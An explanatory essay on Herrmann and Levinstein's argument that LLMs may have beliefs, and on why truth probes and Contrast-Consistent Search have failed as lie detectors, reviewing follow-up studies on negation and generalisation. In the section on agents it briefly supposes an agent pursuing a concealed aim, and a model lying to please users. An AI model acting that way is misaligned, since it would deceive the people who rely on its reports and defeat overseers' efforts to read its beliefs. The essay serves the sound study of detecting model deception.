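# Daniel A. Herrmann on whether language models have beliefs and can be lie-detected

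## Daniel Herrmann and whether a text predictor can have beliefs

Daniel A. Herrmann is a decision theorist and formal epistemologist, a philosopher who uses mathematics to study how agents should make choices and form beliefs. He has written two papers with Benjamin Levinstein on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) criticized two methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal states and replied to critics who hold that LLMs cannot have beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. These questions matter for lie detection because a lie, unlike an honest error, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector for LLMs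 has to start from what the model believes, if it believes anything.

Herrmann was at the University of California, Irvine, when the first paper came out. By November 2023 he was a postdoctoral researcher in the Netherlands, according to the University of Groningen's *PSH lecture by Daniel Herrmann* (2023). His online profile now lists him as an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and the directory PhilPeople lists his papers under that university's philosophy department. Many of these papers are not about chatbots. He has written with Brian Skyrms and with Jacob VanDrunen on signalling and convention, the study of how parties without a shared code develop one. A paper with Gerard Rothfus concerns deference, where one agent lets another's judgement guide its own. In the summer of 2022 he also published two forum posts. One lists projects in formal philosophy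 that might help with AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), and the other connects expected utility with optimisation.

Levinstein, an associate professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, works in the same area, and the university's *Recent Publications* include several of his papers on decision theory. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), a short forum version of their first paper, he and Herrmann introduce themselves as "philosophers, not ML [machine learning] people".

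### Prediction and belief

An LLM takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Herrmann and Levinstein use the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token's embedding takes in information from the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention, and a small neural network transforms the result. The embedding for "in" can therefore draw on the whole phrase, but the embedding for "New" never reflects "Orleans". At the end, the model computes its probabilities from the last token's embedding alone, so everything that bears on the prediction has to reach that embedding. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, software picks a likely token, adds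 it to the prompt and runs the model again.

Training sets the numbers that govern this process. In pre-training, developers feed the model passages of existing text and adjust it slightly each time to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token. In fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Neither stage directly rewards the model for saying what is true.

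Decision theory has a fairly spare notion of belief. An agent has credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and utilities, which measure how much she cares about each outcome. For any act *a* she weighs the utility of each possible outcome by her credence in the state of the world *s* that would produce it:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

She then takes the act with the highest total. Credence is the part of this sum that is supposed to match how things are, and it is there to help her choose. Herrmann and Levinstein keep those two features, tracking the truth and guiding action, and set aside other things people may want from a believer, such as an intention to communicate.

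### The argument that a predictor cannot believe

Emily Bender and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system that strings together linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that it produces text without communicative intent or any model of the world or the reader's mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Murray Shanahan (2022) conceded more in *Talking about Large Language Models*, writing that an LLM may well store knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. But he considered it a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda.

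Levinstein and Herrmann quote both works at length. The reasoning they object to runs roughly like this:

1. All an LLM does, at bottom, is predict which tokens follow which.
2. The internal mechanisms of a system that does only this cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.
3. Only something that can distinguish truth from falsehood has beliefs in the full sense.
4. So an LLM has no beliefs.

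They grant that the output is a prediction, and they do not deny that belief requires some connection to truth. They object to inferring how a system works from the task it performs, since separating true claims from false ones might be a very good way of predicting text.

Their example is an investor who cares only about profit. It would be odd to conclude that she has no beliefs about companies because she is "merely" maximising profit. For example, a share might earn her $10 if the firm does well and lose her $10 if it does badly. If her credence that the firm will do well is 0.6, her expected profit from buying is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = $2, so she buys. If her credence is 0.4, her expected profit is −$2, so she doesn't buy. Her goal is the same in both cases, so the difference in what she does comes entirely from her belief.

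The second paper adds a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favours genes that spread and does not select for truth as such. Yet it produced human beings, who track the truth in some domains some of the time. This seems a better analogy than the investor, whose having beliefs was never in doubt. Natural selection, like training, shapes a system from outside for some other result and may produce truth-tracking as a by-product.

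Levinstein and Herrmann explicitly say that neither comparison shows that LLMs have beliefs. Some environments do not reward accuracy. Smead, one of the theorists they cite, considered strategic situations in which individuals gain by misperceiving the payoffs, though these individuals still have beliefs, even if false ones. There are also environments in which having beliefs brings no benefit. Godfrey-Smith, Sober and others modelled when an organism should learn about its surroundings before acting. If food always lies towards the light, an insect can fly towards the light without forming any belief about where the food is.

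It is not obvious whether tracking the truth helps a model in pre-training. Some internal grasp of physics makes it easier to predict a physics textbook, but a grasp of a myth makes it easier to predict a forum thread in which everyone repeats that myth. A model could predict both by tracking what each kind of writer tends to say, and truth might play only a part in that, or none. So the paper's conclusion that the matter is "largely" empirical looks right, though it is a weaker claim than that language models have beliefs.

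### Updating, and what a model might be about

Shanahan also argued that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless its holder can update beliefs in light of evidence from that world. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) reply in a note to the journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, which thanks Shanahan for comments. They think the requirement is false, but that LLMs could meet it anyway. Training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers inside it) in response to error. A finished model with frozen weights can still learn in context. If a user tells it that a meeting has moved to Tuesday, it will give the day as Tuesday later in that conversation. The change disappears when the conversation ends, but Levinstein and Herrmann see no reason why a temporary update should not count.

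The appeal to learning in context matters more, since people use models after their weights are fixed. A determined sceptic could still say that the model is only predicting from a longer prompt. Its answers alone are not enough to tell whether the new information changes a belief or only the probability of the next word, because that depends on how the model gets from the prompt to the answer.

Levinstein and Herrmann do not reject one part of the sceptical case. Bender and Shanahan both doubt that an LLM's predictions come from any model of the world. Someone could accept that a quantity inside the network varies with the truth of sentences and still deny that it is the sort of thing that can be true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest studying the latent variables a model uses, which are unobserved quantities that help to predict observed ones. For example, a person forecasting coin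 tosses may use an estimate of the coin's bias, which she never sees directly. Researchers need experiments to find such variables in an LLM, and philosophy as well to decide whether any of them counts as a view of the world.

Levinstein has since gone further with Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), they argue that LLMs meet the main condition of each of several philosophical theories of representation. Their central case is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe, a small separate model that reads the network's internal numbers, classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited those numbers, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

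This is good evidence against the claim that a sequence predictor cannot have a model of anything. The authors also report less favorable findings, including one suggesting that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of one-off rules instead of a few principles. Representing a board also falls short of having a state that marks sentences as true. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that LLMs have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

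### Asking, watching and betting

If it is an empirical question whether LLMs have beliefs, answering it requires measurement, but the usual ways of finding out what a person thinks work badly on LLMs.

Asking an LLM what it believes is the obvious way to find out, but it is unreliable because LLMs confidently assert falsehoods, and a question about a model's beliefs is just another prompt. Levinstein and Herrmann think the model is unlikely to answer by consulting an internal record of what it holds true. It only needs to produce a reply that fits its training.

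People also reveal their beliefs through their actions. Someone who keeps putting money into the S&P 500 expects it to rise, even if she never says so. There was much less behavioural evidence for the LLMs of 2023, since all they did was produce text.

That text also depends on everything in the prompt and on what the prompt leaves out, so no wording lets the experimenter learn what the model "really" thinks independently of the conversation. Economists face a similar problem when they study people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when the same options are described in different words, and Gilboa and colleagues have asked whether the subjects were treating the wording itself as evidence. If they were, the experiment partly changed the beliefs it was meant to reveal.

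Decision theorists have a standard remedy for loose talk, which is to attach money to it. Offer someone a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true; if she picks P, she thinks P more likely. To get an actual number, pay her by the Brier score, a rule that comes from weather forecasting. She announces a credence *x* in some proposition. In Herrmann and Levinstein's version she receives:

- $1 − (1 − *x*)² if the proposition is true
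- $1 − *x*² if it is false

Suppose her real credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7. If she announces 0.7, she gets 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it stays dry, so she expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 79 cents. If she announces 1, she gets a dollar if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, so she expects 70 cents. If she announces 0.5, she gets 75 cents either way. In general, someone with credence *p* who announces *x* expects 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)² dollars. Only the last term depends on what she announces, and it is zero exactly when *x* = *p*. Anyone who wants to maximise expected money therefore does best by reporting her true credence, and rules with this property are called "strictly proper". A simpler rule that paid *x* dollars for rain and 1 − *x* for no rain would not be strictly proper, because the same forecaster would do best by announcing 1.

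The device works only if the subject wants the money. A researcher can type an offer of payment into a prompt, but the model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether the model would care about it if it could.

Training applies a strictly proper scoring rule to LLMs. The standard pre-training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and a model minimizes this penalty on average by giving each token its real chance of coming next. But these probabilities are about text. After the words "The Great Wall of China is visible from", the token "space" should get a high probability, whether or not astronauts can see the wall.

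### What agents change

The premise that LLMs show little behaviour is weaker than it was in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that these systems do no long-term planning, have no bodies and have "no robust ways of bending the world to their will". By 2026 developers had built LLMs into agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as code editors and web browsers. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a large job into parts, write and debug code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Some LLMs also control robotic limbs. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the view that text is too limited a medium for action, because a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires.

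This gives the observer something closer to the investor's record of trades. If an agent told to fix a failing test first opens the file that handles dates, that looks like a small bet that the fault is there. An observer would learn much more about the agent's beliefs from thousands of such choices than from one chat answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations. The goals come from the user's prompt, so the agent's desires are in a sense borrowed. The agent keeps no stock of beliefs from one session to the next. And the dispositions that current training produces may be a shallow patchwork of tendencies from different training stages and instructions, with no single ranking of goals behind them.

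A goal borrowed from the prompt partly helps someone who wants to measure belief, though. An observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its actions only by knowing what the agent wants, and here the prompt states it. But this works only while the agent actually pursues that goal. An agent with a concealed aim would open files for other reasons, so the observer would draw the wrong conclusions about its beliefs when people most need the right ones.

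A related difficulty is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change an LLM's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have minds, and they sketch two replies. Each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or the model may have stable beliefs and pursue one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case its shifting answers are evidence of lying. A sceptic will say that the model never had any beliefs. All three explanations can fit the same transcripts. Agents have made the behavioural evidence much richer than it was in 2024, but it still doesn't settle which explanation is right.

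### Looking inside

The evidence available about LLMs is nearly the reverse of the evidence available about humans. Until a few decades ago, people had almost no access to what went on in one another's heads, yet they quite successfully explained each other's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. By contrast, researchers with a model's weights can read every embedding at every layer, change one and see what happens to the output, and restart the model from the same state as often as they like.

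Researchers cannot easily understand what they find inside an LLM. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of different bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with twigs that still run differently inside each one. Similarly, an LLM that writes like a person may work in a quite unfamiliar way. Herrmann made much the same point in a March 2026 talk. According to the notice for the talk, Bennington College's *Can We Attribute Beliefs and Desires to AIs?* (2026), we can "crack open" an AI system but often struggle to make sense of the contents.

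Herrmann and Levinstein nevertheless propose to look for beliefs inside the model. They concede that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation, but argue on practical grounds that, for LLMs, the internal evidence is better than the behavioural evidence. They want to find a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and then uses that tag to produce its output. Researchers first tried to find this mechanism with probes.

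## Truth probes and why they failed the tests

To build a truth probe, a researcher collects sentences, labels each one true or false, and runs them through the LLM. For each sentence she saves the embedding of the last token at some chosen layer, since earlier tokens' embeddings cannot reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives that list of numbers and nothing else. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

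*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the embedding, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for sentences labelled true and close to 0 for those labelled false, without changing the LLM. The weights define a direction in embedding space. Researchers call it a "truth direction" if true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

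A probe's good score on its training sentences is weak evidence that it detects truth, because the true sentences may share some other feature. So the test uses new sentences, preferably of a different kind.

### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) likewise thought that tracking truth would help an LLM predict text. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception.

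Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they filled in sentences from tables and made false ones by taking a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by picking up facts about cities, for example.

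At the best layer, the probe averaged 71% accuracy on the LLM OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7b, where guessing would give 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b whether each statement was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. Azaria and Mitchell took this as evidence that LLMs internally represent whether a statement is true.

### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann reimplemented the method on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model from Meta with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They added 10,000 sentences about capital cities and kept the best of ten probes in each condition. Their probes did about as well on ordinary sentences as the originals.

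Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test sentences. If a model takes "The earth orbits the sun" to be true, it should take "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" to be false, and a probe that reads its beliefs should give a low number for the negated sentence. The table shows accuracy at three layers. For the last column, they trained new probes on all the ordinary sentences, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated sentences about companies.

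| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |

A probe that ignored "not" would misjudge the negation of nearly every sentence it had judged correctly, and would score about 18%. The actual probes scored roughly twice that, so they responded to negation in some way, but they still misjudged most negated sentences. The results for Companies were similar, with scores of 72–77% on the ordinary sentences, 43–56% on their negations and 57–63% after the wider training.

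The last column is the most damaging because those probes misjudged the negations of facts they had trained on. It is less damaging than it looks, because the 550 negated sentences made up only about one in thirty of the training set, so a probe could do well in training while handling negation badly. Levinstein and Herrmann thought that more negated examples would probably produce better probes. They concluded that the original probes had found some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not elsewhere.

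### Was it the wrong layer, or the wrong model?

Levinstein and Herrmann chose late layers because they assumed that a model processes grammar and word meaning before it evaluates truth. Readers of the forum version of their paper disagreed. One commented that the last layers seem to deal mostly with individual tokens, and that more abstract features tend to be in the middle layers. Another had found the best probe for a later Llama model at layer 22 of 80, and recommended averaging over all tokens instead of using only the last one.

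Azaria and Mitchell's figures support the point about layers, since their probe on Llama 2 reached 83% accuracy at the middle layer and 71% at the last. Levinstein and Herrmann compared a sentence's final word with its full stop and found little difference, but they did not try averaging across tokens.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe scores every false sentence above every true one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on plain sentences from layer 4 onward, but between layers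 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated ones. This inversion disappeared in the middle layers, and a probe at layer 25 still handled negation well.

So the readers were right that the layer matters a great deal, but in this model the trouble was in the early layers, and Levinstein and Herrmann had looked at late ones. Trying every layer and keeping the one with the best score on ordinary sentences would not reliably fix the problem, because several layers with excellent scores had negation backwards.

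*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes that such inversions arise because truth is represented along two directions. Along the first, true sentences score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the second, true sentences score higher if they are plain but lower if they are negated. Suppose that truth moves a plain sentence's embedding 1 unit along the first direction and 2 units along the second. A probe trained only on plain sentences will weight the directions in about that proportion. With weights of 1 and 2, a true plain sentence scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 points more than a false one, but a true negated sentence scores 3 points less than a false negated one, because 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Training on both kinds of sentence allows a probe to separate the two directions, and a classifier built this way reached 94% accuracy on simple statements.

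Poulis and colleagues found that the relative strength of these directions changes with depth. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, compared with 10% for the general direction. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two explained about the same amount, and in later layers the general direction explained more.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and attribute the inconsistency to the LLM, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain sentences from six topics and tested them on the negations. The bar for success was low, an AUROC above 0.5. The probes cleared it on none of the six topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. The trend is fairly clear,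 and it suggests that LLaMA 30b, from the first Llama generation, may not have had a consistent representation of truth for any probe to find. Whether the fault lay in the LLM or the probe, someone who relied on the probe's output would have been misled.

### Beyond negation

If a probe reads a model's beliefs, it should work on any sentence the model can understand, not just negated ones.

Some newer results are encouraging. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and found that they also worked on sentences joined by "and" or "or", and on questions with answers. They also had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of a set of trivia questions several times, and 55% of the answers were correct. When they kept only the answers that a probe marked as true, about 80% of the total, accuracy rose to 64%. The filter is useful, but more than a third of the answers it kept were wrong.

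Probes do worse on statements that require working something out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. On these, a probe trained on the same kind of sentence with two names had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing, while one trained on five-name sentences reached 0.82. So the embeddings did carry information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on sums with two or three steps.

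The wording of the prompt also affects what a probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann had suggested telling the model to think hard about a sentence before probing it, in case this made any representation of truth easier to find. Poulis and colleagues tried something similar, asking the model whether each statement was correct. For simple facts, the resulting truth direction was nearly at right angles to the one they found without the question. The question did help probes trained on arithmetic carry over to facts, but if the model stored a single "true" tag, asking about a statement should not change the tag's direction so much.

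Other tests in 2025 showed similar limits. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, among others, on altered versions of true and false statements. They concluded that the signal such probes read depends on how closely a statement superficially resembles familiar text. According to *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on single statements do quite well on short conversations that end with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie comes earlier.

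These studies resolve much of the problem raised by the 2023 experiment. In a capable enough model, at a suitable layer, a simple probe can distinguish true from false short factual sentences, with or without "not". The studies do not support the idea that a single direction marks truth in every kind of sentence. However, Poulis and colleagues tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Bao and colleagues tested none larger than 70 billion, so the most capable models of 2026 might be more consistent.

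### What labels cannot separate

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that training probes on labelled data would remain a problem even if the probes passed such tests. They compare it to a known failure in image recognition, where a classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to sort by background, and then call a cow on a beach a camel.

The background is harder to vary for truth, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled. They have to leave out "We are morally responsible for our choices", claims about how a higher minimum wage would affect unemployment, and even "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining sentences, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community". If a training set has 1,000 well-known truths and 1,000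 well-known falsehoods, a probe that detects truth and a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" will both classify all 2,000 sentences correctly and will differ only on sentences outside the set.

Wrong labels make this worse. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts dataset labels the statement that humans have five senses as true, though it is not clearly true. A probe for what textbooks tend to claim would do better on that item than a probe for truth.

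Levinstein and Herrmann grant that better data would rule out some of these rivals. Researchers can choose sentences that have the rival property but are false, or that are true but lack it. Popular misconceptions, for example, are false but widely believed. Obscure facts are true, but few people have any opinion on them, and the original data already contain plenty of these, such as the atomic number of scandium. But no labelled set can rule out "true, and the labellers could check it", because every true sentence in the set has that property. This matters because people mostly want a lie detector for claims they cannot check themselves.

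The replies about layers, directions and better models don't answer this argument, because all those probes learned from labelled sentences. Bao and colleagues concede this, writing that their probes are likely capturing an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truths. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, one of its authors accepted that the general direction might be a combination of other features, but pointed out that it had held up on new topics and new types of statement. That is the right kind of evidence, but it can only make rival explanations less likely one at a time.

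### Contrast-Consistent Search

Researchers could try to avoid the problem with labels by doing without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that would still work where human judges can no longer tell what is true. They relied on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and expected few other features inside a model to follow it.

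Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The researcher extracts an embedding for each sentence. She then subtracts the average embedding of all the plain sentences from each plain one, and does the same for the negated group. This step, called normalisation, is meant to hide which sentence of a pair contains "not". The probe turns the two embeddings into numbers *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training looks for weights that make this loss small on average:

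loss = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. That alone would allow a probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises it unless one of the numbers is close to 0. Some examples:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
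| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training therefore pushes a CCS probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the LLM is, so the probe could at best show whether the LLM accepts or rejects a statement, not how confident the LLM is.

The loss does not measure whether a probe's outputs match the truth. A probe that detects the word "not", giving 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to every negated one, achieves the lowest possible loss, zero, but its accuracy is 50% if half the plain sentences are true.

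Burns and colleagues nonetheless reported good results. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71% of the time, against 67% for the models' own answers. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80% to 71%, while CCS remained accurate, as a lie detector should, scoring above 80%. But CCS was only about 62% accurate on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as GPT and Llama.

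Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b, using the scientific facts and company sentences with their negations. The probes reached very low losses, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers score the probe both ways and keep the better result. This makes 50% the minimum accuracy, and even random guesses will usually score slightly higher.

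At layer 56, the probe's output averaged 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, so it was detecting "not" despite the normalisation. At layer 52, the averages were 0.39 and 0.60. The probe reached a low loss there in some other way, and its accuracy was 50.2%.

The journal version of the paper narrows this finding, which came from probes that were small neural networks. Levinstein and Herrmann thank Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, for pointing out that linear probes could not separate the plain sentences from the negated ones after normalisation. Subtracting each group's average gives both groups the same average along any direction, so no cut-off can put one group entirely above the other. A neural network can still use differences in how the two groups are spread out. The linear probes did no better at finding truth, and instead found other low-loss directions unrelated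 to it.

### Coherence without truth

A cleverer normalisation might hide the word "not" from every kind of probe. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would be enough, because too many things besides truth are coherent. For any sentence *x* and any property *P*, the laws of probability guarantee that

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not-*x* or not-*P*) = 1

For example, let *x* be "Bananas are berries", which is true in botany, and let *P* be "most people believe it". Suppose *x* has a probability of 0.9 and, if it is true, there is a 0.3 chance that most people believe it. Then "true and commonly believed" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and its negation, "false or not commonly believed", has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. A probe that gave *x* 0.27 and its negation 0.73 would have a consistency loss of zero, yet it would classify a probably true sentence as false. The confidence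 term would push the two values further towards 0 and 1.

Researchers could demand more coherence, for instance by checking that the numbers behave properly for sentences with "and" and "or". This would exclude some properties, but not "person X believes it" if person X is reasonably consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) cite this argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and prove a more general result for CCS. For any division of questions into two groups, however arbitrary, a probe has the lowest possible loss if it outputs 1 and 0 for the pairs in one group and 0 and 1 for the pairs in the other. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so the team also ran experiments.

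In one test, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS was supposed to identify whether each review was positive, but its accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly sorted the prompts by which word had been added. In another test, the prompt described a character called Alice who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer instead of the correct one, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

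Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. Labels can keep a probe from tracking an irrelevant word, but they again limit training to questions that people can already answer.

The Alice case is more worrying because similar cases could occur in ordinary text. A model can predict what people write more easily if it represents what different people believe, and those beliefs may be as coherent as any the model has of its own. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect methods with extra consistency conditions to have the same problem. They acknowledge that in a simpler version of the Alice test, the probe may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. But if a model does represent Alice's beliefs alongside its own, telling them apart requires evidence about which ones it uses to produce its answers, which neither kind of probe provides.

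## Four standards for calling a representation a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann use a story about stock tips to explain what a probe leaves out. A man earns money by forecasting share prices accurately. He gets all his information from his uncle, who is always wrong, so he reverses it. If the uncle is 90% confident that a share will rise, the nephew might announce 10%. The nephew's forecasts rest entirely on his uncle's advice, but they are not his uncle's beliefs.

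A probe is in the nephew's position. Training penalises the probe for its errors but doesn't change the LLM, so the probe learns to turn the embeddings into accurate numbers in any way that works. Even a perfectly accurate probe might therefore not output the LLM's credences. In the story, we know that 10% is not the uncle's credence because he buys the shares.

Levinstein and Herrmann connect this to three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for a pattern of activity in a language model to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to do its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The nephew's forecasts carry information about share prices, but the uncle doesn't use them.

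In their second paper, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2025, Herrmann and Levinstein replace Harding's list with four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, and the better an internal state does on them, the more helpful it is to think of the state as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold. To qualify, though, a state must play something like the role of belief inside the LLM, and people must be able to find and interpret it.

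### Accuracy

A state is accurate if the beliefs researchers decode from it are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. If the state encodes credences, researchers can measure its accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule. This standard matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why LLMs perform so well. If the decoded beliefs are mostly false and the model performs just as well, calling the state a belief does not help explain that performance.

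Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to the principle of charity, as used by the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Davidson argued that we can only make sense of someone's beliefs if we start by assuming that most of them are true, though the person may still turn out to be wrong about a great deal. An interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language begins with questions such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and takes up topics like monetary policy later.

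It might be more philosophically appealing to require only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. Researchers choose an LLM's training data, so they could feed it falsehoods, like Descartes's demon, and it would then be reasonable for the model to believe them. Lewis's version of charity is closer to this standard, since he would attribute to a person the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training.

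Herrmann and Levinstein call this position tenable but reject it for practical reasons. It is hard to know which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. Reasonable beliefs also explain success less well than true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein make an exception for models trained on specially curated or synthetic data, for which reasonableness might be the better test.

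They hope to find true beliefs first and then use the same method to detect systematically false ones. Accuracy alone isn't enough for the second step, because a state can be right about settled facts without reflecting the model's mistakes. Accuracy also has the same weakness as training on labelled sentences, because too many other properties coincide with truth on settled questions.

### Coherence

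A coherent state at least approximately obeys the rules of logic, or the laws of probability if it encodes credences. It should also give the same result for sentences with the same meaning, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same credence as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein add that the state should be "rich", meaning the method for decoding it also works on logical combinations of sentences.

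For example, suppose a researcher decodes a credence of 0.95 in "Paris is in France" and 0.9 in "Proust was a French author". The credence in "Paris is not in France" should then be 0.05. The credence that both original sentences are true should be between 0.85 (0.95 + 0.9 − 1) and 0.9 (the lower of the two credences). A decoded value of 0.6 would break the rules, and 0.84 would break them only slightly.

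Theories of rational belief generally require this kind of consistency. Measurement needs it too, because otherwise the answer would depend on the researcher's choice of wording. Without it, there would also be no single way the model took the world to be. Human beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, so Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make the notion of belief useful.

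Researchers can test coherence without knowing what is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a model's credences in the two should add up to 1. The test is weak because representations of too many things other than truth also pass it, as the experiments with Contrast-Consistent Search showed. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include "true at world *w*", where *w* is a possible world other than ours. A representation of what is true in a consistent work of fiction would also pass.

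### Uniformity

Unlike coherence, which concerns logically related sentences, uniformity requires that a state can be decoded in the same way across subjects, whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or a job applicant. If the LLM used the same direction in its embeddings for two subjects but reversed it for one, that would count as two ways of decoding.

This standard matters most for questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers can check a probe only on questions with known answers, so they need some reason to think it measures the same thing on the others.

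Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the truth direction seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. One of their three main hypotheses was that LLMs represent truth separately for different types of statement. Their later work was more favourable to uniformity. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark argued in 2024 that large enough models have a clear linear structure for truth that carries over between datasets. The probes that failed to transfer from one-step to multi-step sums still count against a strong form of uniformity, at least in small models.

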